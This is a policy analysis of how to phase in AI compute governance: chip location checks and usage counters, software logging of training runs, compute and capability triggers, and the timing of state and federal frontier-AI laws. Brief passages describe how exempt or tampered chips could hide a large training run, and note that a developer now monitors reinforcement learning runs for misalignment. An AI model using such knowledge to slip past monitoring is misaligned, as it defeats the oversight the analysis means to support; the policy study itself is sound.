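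A small share of old chips can still be a lot of computing power. By the end of 2025, companies and other buyers had bought the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million. A rule that started at the end of 2025 and covered only new chips would therefore have exempted enough computing power for about 13 such data centres, and each year of delay multiplies the exempt amount by about 2.5. Three years after the rule starts, 94% coverage might be enough to show regulators how companies use most AI chips, but it would not rule out a large hidden training run on the other 6%.

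The number of exempt chips would fall as old ones are retired. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that AI chips last about three years, or that a new generation arrives every two. If the three-year figure is right, nearly all exempt chips would be gone three years after the start date. Owners may keep them longer while chips are scarce, and people who buy smuggled chips have even more reason to.

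Worldwide totals are also a poor guide to the US location rule because it covers exported chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where the June text would require no checks. The share of chips abroad that the rule covers would depend on how fast the stock there grows, which may differ from the worldwide rate.

### How long a mechanism takes to build

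The formula starts counting when new chips carry the mechanism, which may be years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure counter that records how much computing a chip does. Deploying it widely enough would take another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

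Those last four years are mostly for replacement. A counter built into new chips does not cover the chips that customers already own, and Ansari quotes a designer of such mechanisms who expects replacing old AI chips to take longer than designing and manufacturing new ones. With a T of nine months, chips with the counter would supply half of all computing power after nine months and about 97% after four years. On those numbers, four years seems to be the time needed to cover nearly all chips, as an international treaty might require.

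The formula is optimistic, though, because it assumes that every chip sold after the start date has the counter. A manufacturer would more likely add the counter to one generation while still selling the previous one. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's older generations tended to take about four years from their introduction to fall below half of the total computing power of its chips.

Two other mechanisms could be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the vast majority of the approaches it covers need years of research, but that inspections could start immediately. It adds that engineers could probably design and test one type of secure add-on processor in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

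| Mechanism | Needs new chips? | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records of chip use | No | Available now |
| On-site inspections | No | Could start at once |
| Location checks by timed messages | No | One to four years |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | No | Under two years to design and test, plus installation |
| Secure counter built into the chip | Yes | 18 months to four years, then about four years for wide use |

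Retrofits matter more the longer a government waits, because manufacturers keep selling chips without the mechanism. They also carry risks for the owner. A tamper-proof case can make a chip harder to repair, and false alarms that are rare for any one chip could repeatedly interrupt a training run that uses thousands.

Developers can add software logs in months because they control the program and can update it centrally. OpenAI, for example, says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, a stage of training based on trial and reward, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers had found such runs unmonitored that summer. Organisations with many old systems take longer, as US agencies did with their security logs. A developer's newest training systems are probably easier to change than a government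 department's servers.

Software-only location checks are also fairly quick and cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set up and maintain them over several years, using several dozen servers. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its computations, and a regulator could use them before any secure version exists. But Nvidia built them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software can tamper with them. They would work better for monitoring a cooperative cloud company than for catching a developer trying to hide a training run.

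Chip features have to fit into a design cycle. If chipmakers start a new generation every two years, a requirement issued just after they settle a design could miss that generation and be delayed by up to two years. A government that wants counters built into chips by 2031 therefore has to publish the specification years earlier, but it could order software logs much closer to the date. It could require existing records first, then software checks, then built-in counters, although the existing records would be the easiest to falsify.

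Ansari adds that a government can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. China is investing heavily in its own production, and experts disagree about how far behind it is. If China catches up before the eight years are over, many developers could be buying their chips elsewhere by the time a government finishes developing a counter.

### Starting duties by compute or capability

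A rule can tie the start of a duty to what a developer does, so that the duty applies sooner if AI advances faster than expected. The simplest trigger is the amount of compute used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses a compute threshold for risk assessments and incident reports: it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses a systemic risk. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they usually know before a run starts whether it will exceed the threshold.

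A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. Some researchers have proposed raising the EU threshold tenfold, which at that rate would offset only about 17 months of growth. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. A company can train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that stays under the threshold. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so it might never reach the threshold. Regulators also currently rely on developers' own figures.

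A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, so it avoids the problem of efficient small models. Anthropic has set one for itself. It plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year. The company said in August 2026 that it had not reached that point. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR then spent 11 weeks checking and estimated that progress was about twice as fast as a year before.

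A regulator may need the trigger most when the measurement is least certain. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast includes values on both sides of Anthropic's threshold, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version. One METR researcher, quoted by thezvi, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. The 11 weeks were also about as long as the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so a developer could release a new model before an investigation of the old one ended.

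Routine tests have similar limits. METR warned in May 2026 that its task-length estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. One evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some releases. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. ErnestScribbler calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could make the estimate of a model's task length 2.3 times too high or too low. With a doubling time of 131 days, that error could set off a trigger about five months early or late.

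In 2026, models that anyone can download and run have trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If a logging duty took effect six months after the event that triggered it, other companies, some of them outside the regulator's reach, might already offer similar models.

Triggers also come too late for hardware that takes years to develop. A better arrangement would set a fixed date for developers and chipmakers to have the equipment ready, and use the trigger only to switch on the stricter monitoring. The companies would pay for equipment they might never use, and chip owners might fear that a government would switch it on for other reasons. But the regulator would no longer need to predict in 2026 how capable models will be in 2029, and a late trigger would delay monitoring by weeks or months instead of a whole design cycle.

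### Short steps and earlier dates

Short steps with a review between them let a regulator learn without relying on a single measurement. The new US security-log schedule, whose steps are a few months apart, comes closest to this. For AI, a first step might require basic logs within six months, and after a review the regulator would decide how much detail to add. This approach suits software, which developers can change repeatedly at low cost.

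But every review gives firms a reason to wait and a chance to lobby. Suppliers may also invest less without a firm schedule like the one the SEC chose for company accounts. Reviews can take longer than the steps themselves. The EU needed just over eight months to change its AI dates. At METR's two rates, the length of tasks AI can finish would have grown two- to fourfold in that time. The regulator could reduce the problem by making each step take effect automatically unless it publishes a reason for delay. It would then have to watch suppliers closely, or it could repeat Canada's shortage of certified truck recorders. Tying each step to the readiness of standards, as the EU first proposed, avoids that risk but lets the slowest standards committee set the timetable.

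Governments can also bring a law's deadlines forward after a serious incident, as they did for ships after the attacks of 2001. Officials could write the shorter timetable in advance to avoid negotiating it in a crisis. This would work for software logs, and for location checks once the servers and procedures exist. It would do little for a chip counter still in development, because an incident doesn't shorten the time needed to develop it.

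If regulators bring deadlines forward only after an incident, somebody has to be harmed first, and without logs investigators may not recognise that AI was involved. If reporting an incident brought a developer's own deadline forward, the developer would have a reason not to report it. Bringing the date forward for every developer at once would weaken that incentive, but the rule would still depend on someone outside the company finding out about the incident.

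## Which AI developers should comply first when they compete

Even a developer that wants the whole industry to keep better logs has a reason not to start alone. If logging slows its work while a close rival does not slow down, the rival may release a better model first and take its customers. The order in which firms must comply therefore affects which firms win customers, as well as what they pay to comply.

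### Two developers and one logging rule

Suppose two developers, A and B, would each make $10 billion a year if neither logged. The figures are invented. Logging costs a firm $0.2 billion a year, and a firm that logs while its rival does not also loses $2 billion in profit to that rival. Each firm's logging makes a serious accident less likely. Because an accident would damage trust in both firms, one firm's logs are worth $0.5 billion a year to each of them.

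| | B does not log | B logs |
|---|---|---|
| A does not log | A $10.0 billion, B $10.0 billion | A $12.5 billion, B $8.3 billion |
| A logs | A $8.3 billion, B $12.5 billion | A $10.8 billion, B $10.8 billion |

A earns more if it doesn't log, whether or not B does, and the same is true for B. So neither firm logs, and each makes $10 billion, although each would make $10.8 billion if both logged. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

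A law that starts on the same day for both firms can get them to $10.8 billion if the expected penalty for secretly breaking it is larger than the $1.7 billion a year that a firm would gain by doing so. A voluntary agreement has no such penalty. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors.

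Now suppose the law applies to A a year before B, because A is slightly larger. A makes $8.3 billion in the first year while B makes $12.5 billion. A would not be better off than with no law until the fourth year, or later if B kept some of the customers it had won. A largest-first schedule can therefore lead a firm to oppose a law it would have supported if everyone had to comply at the same time.

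The result depends on how much profit the exempt rival can take from the firm that logs. Let c be the cost of logging, b the benefit to each firm when either one logs, and L the profit a firm loses by logging alone. Both firms gain from a common rule if 2b > c, but a firm gains from logging alone only if b > c + L. In the example, A would log without any law if L were below $0.3 billion. Giving extra time to a small firm that shares few of A's customers does little harm to A, while giving it to a close competitor can do a lot.

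The $2 billion loss may be an overestimate for basic logging. If logging slowed a developer's research by 2%, the developer would fall behind by about seven days a year. At that rate, a two-week lead would last about two years and a four-month lead about 16 years. The harm would grow faster if AI were speeding up the research, because small delays would then compound. A rule that makes a launch wait for an outside review would set a developer back more. METR's check of Anthropic's research speed took 11 weeks, and a wait that long would use up nearly two-thirds of a four-month lead.

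### Whether cost is the real barrier

No frontier developer seems to have published an estimate of what a logging duty would cost it. The audit trail of US stock and options trades gives a rough comparison. Its central database handles hundreds of billions of records a day on a 2026 budget of $156 million. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill described below, starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. A database as expensive as the audit trail's would cost less than 5% of that annual spending.

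This leaves out the systems that brokers built to report their trades, which the SEC expected to cost far more than the database. AI logs may also contain long passages of text instead of short fixed fields, but a developer would be recording its own systems and not a whole market. Money is probably not the main obstacle for the largest developers. But the same database would take about half the budget of a developer that spends $300 million a year on AI, so a lighter duty makes sense for it.

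Other burdens may matter more, and most of them do not shrink with time as the price of a device can:

- **Trade secrets.** Records of training runs can reveal a developer's methods, much as order records can reveal a trading firm's strategy. California lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must keep the full versions for five years.
- **Users' privacy.** Storing every conversation would create a large file of personal information. Logs of training runs and of AI agents working inside the company would contain much less of it, so a regulator could start with those.
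- **Slower systems.** A program can write a log entry in the background with little delay. A check that must finish before an AI agent takes each step is different. At half a second a check, an agent that takes 1,000 steps would lose more than eight minutes.
- **Engineers' time.** The people who know a training system well enough to add logs to it are often the people improving it, and a developer cannot quickly hire more of them.

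A later deadline saves engineers' time, because a developer can build logging into its next system instead of altering the current one. It does not protect trade secrets or prevent rivals from gaining a competitive advantage. Protecting trade secrets requires limits on who can see the logs, and preventing a competitive advantage requires giving close competitors the same deadline.

### How three states chose

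California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier developers. Each law sets a size threshold and requires every firm above it to start complying on the same day.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

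New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that registration had opened. Illinois became the third state to act when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

| Law | Start | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days |
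| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, first stage | January 2027 | File a statement of ownership and contacts; protect whistleblowers |
| Illinois SB 315, second stage | January 2028 | Publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |

These laws require documents and reports, but none of them orders a developer to install monitoring or logging equipment or sets a format for event logs. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as relying on developers' own disclosures, with Illinois adding outside verification. Because auditors need something to check, the Illinois law may lead developers to keep better records, but developers still decide which records to keep.

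Illinois staged its law by type of duty. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the 2028 date gives developers time to build compliance programmes and combine them with those for the other two states. Auditors need the time too. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, apparently of an earlier version of SB 53, describes delaying audits until 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry could grow. California's final law does not require audits. Illinois allowed just under 18 months between signing and the start of its audit duty. If too few auditors are ready by then, Illinois could face the kind of shortage Canada had with its truck recorders.

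Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate nationwide. In terms of the two-firm example, the states have set roughly the same date for established rivals, and rules this light should slow them only slightly. California lets developers publish the report on a new model on the day of release, so the report need not delay the launch.

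The penalties would not stop a firm that stood to gain billions. The pre-signing text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. That may be enough to deter a large developer from leaving out a document, since it gains little by doing so, but it would be far too little to enforce a rule that required costly monitoring.

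The revenue test also lags behind growth. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, so for most of 2027 it could compete with larger firms under lighter rules. Once a firm qualifies, the Illinois bill gives it 90 days to hire an auditor, which is short enough to limit the advantage.

California's rules on marking AI-generated content come closer to requiring equipment. Another 2025 law, AB 853, set different deadlines for companies in different roles. Since August 2026, companies with large generative AI systems have had to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems create. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users the origin data that such marks carry. From January 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must ensure that new devices can add similar data to genuine recordings.

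The order follows the supply chain, since platforms can only show marks that have already been added. Camera makers come last, which gives them time to change their designs, and devices first made before 2028 are exempt. Firms at the same stage share a deadline, so rival AI companies all start on the same date even though the full rollout takes 17 months.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. It grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, included a three-year limit on state rules. The FRONTIER Act's three tiers all apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

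| Tier | Size threshold over the past 36 months | Added duties | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours | No separate start date |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Safety framework, registration, yearly audit | One year after the bill becomes law |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body | One year after the first such body is licensed and has capacity |

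Developers that reach a higher tier later would have 90 days to comply, if that falls after the general deadline. The bill sets periods rather than calendar dates. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Department would have to issue the main rules by 28 December, and large developers would have to comply by 1 July 2028. If Commerce licensed the first assessor in April 2028, very large developers would have until April 2029 to hire an assessor.

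Starting the clock for the last deadline when an assessor is licensed avoids ordering firms to buy a service that nobody sells. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a federal proposal, warned that the proposal's audits and risk evaluations depended on methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. However, licensing just one assessor would start the clock for every very large developer, even if that assessor could take only one client. Commerce could also postpone the duty indefinitely by licensing nobody. Starting the clock only when licensed assessors could serve every firm in the top tier, and setting a fixed final date, would deal with both problems.

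Another weakness is that Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Congress would have to pass another law to include it. California requires yearly reviews of its definitions, starting by January 2027, and these can recommend changes in either direction.

The July bill would also displace the California, New York and Illinois statutes, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If its clause on state rules took effect on signing, large developers could have up to a year after the state duties ended and before the main federal ones began. US agencies had a similar gap when the White House cancelled their old security-log rules. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that technology groups argue differing state rules are too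 burdensome. Keeping the state rules until the federal deadline would add little to that burden.

Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that the outline would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as the federal one. Developers would choose their own assessors at first, and the Commerce Department would assign them once enough were licensed for a category of risk. This staging is sensible because assessments would start early and become more independent as the number of assessors grows.

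As of early December 2026, the bill has no clear path to passage. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. AP found no consensus in Congress on which core ideas could go into a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027, so developers should plan around the state dates.

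### Small developers, open models and foreign rivals

One argument for sparing small developers is that the fixed costs of compliance are harder to bear for a firm with few sales. If those costs drive out small firms, the largest developers face less competition. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argues that tying the duties to large AI investments lets smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with "unnecessary federal red tape".

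The opposing argument is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how much its developer earns. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also found that their models might pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, which might require more legislation. Small firms are not always the low-risk ones. Before electronic recorders, small truck carriers had the most hours-of-service violations.

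The choice of threshold determines which of these arguments a schedule follows. The table applies four tests to three invented developers, all of which have trained a model above the compute threshold. The last column comes from a framework Anthropic published in June 2026. The framework would cover developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

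| Developer, with yearly figures | "Large" under state laws? | Tier in the July FRONTIER bill | Continuing assessment under the November outline? | In Anthropic's framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue $20 billion, AI spending $15 billion | Yes | Very large | Yes | Yes |
| No revenue, AI spending $4 billion | No | Lowest | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue $100 million, AI spending $0.5 billion | No | Large | No | No |

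Revenue is a poor test for a developer like the second one. A laboratory with $12 billion from investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models and still face only the lightest duties under the state laws and the July bill. Spending is a better guide because it pays for the computing and researchers that make a model capable. The November outline's test, $5 billion of AI spending over 36 months, would include that laboratory.

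Anthropic stands to gain from its own proposal, since a firm that must comply anyway benefits when its close rivals have to comply too. That does not make a broad test wrong, because the two-firm example gives the same reason for including every close competitor.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have no logs of what people do with a model on their own machines and cannot withdraw it. A logging duty could cover these developers' training runs and safety tests but not the model's use. Because a release is permanent, the checks before it matter more, which is a reason not to give open developers extra time for those checks. California leaves out a small company that only adapts someone else's open model, because a frontier developer there must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute.

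Foreign rivals are the hardest case. President Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and has bristled at anything that might hinder it, according to AP. The chip bill's waiver for undue burdens on US competitiveness reflects a similar worry. If an American developer must keep logs and a Chinese rival doesn't have to, the American developer is in A's position in the example, and a common deadline is not an option.

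Regulators can partly offset the disadvantage to American developers by applying the rule to every company that sells in the United States, wherever it is based, as ports do with foreign ships. This would cover a foreign company's paid services in the United States, but not its training runs at home or the free models it publishes online. The remaining disadvantage depends on how burdensome the rule is. Epoch AI put the best open models, many of them Chinese, about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, and logging that delayed developers by a week a year would barely change that gap. Long reviews before each launch could change it more, so they need an agreement with other governments much more than logging does.
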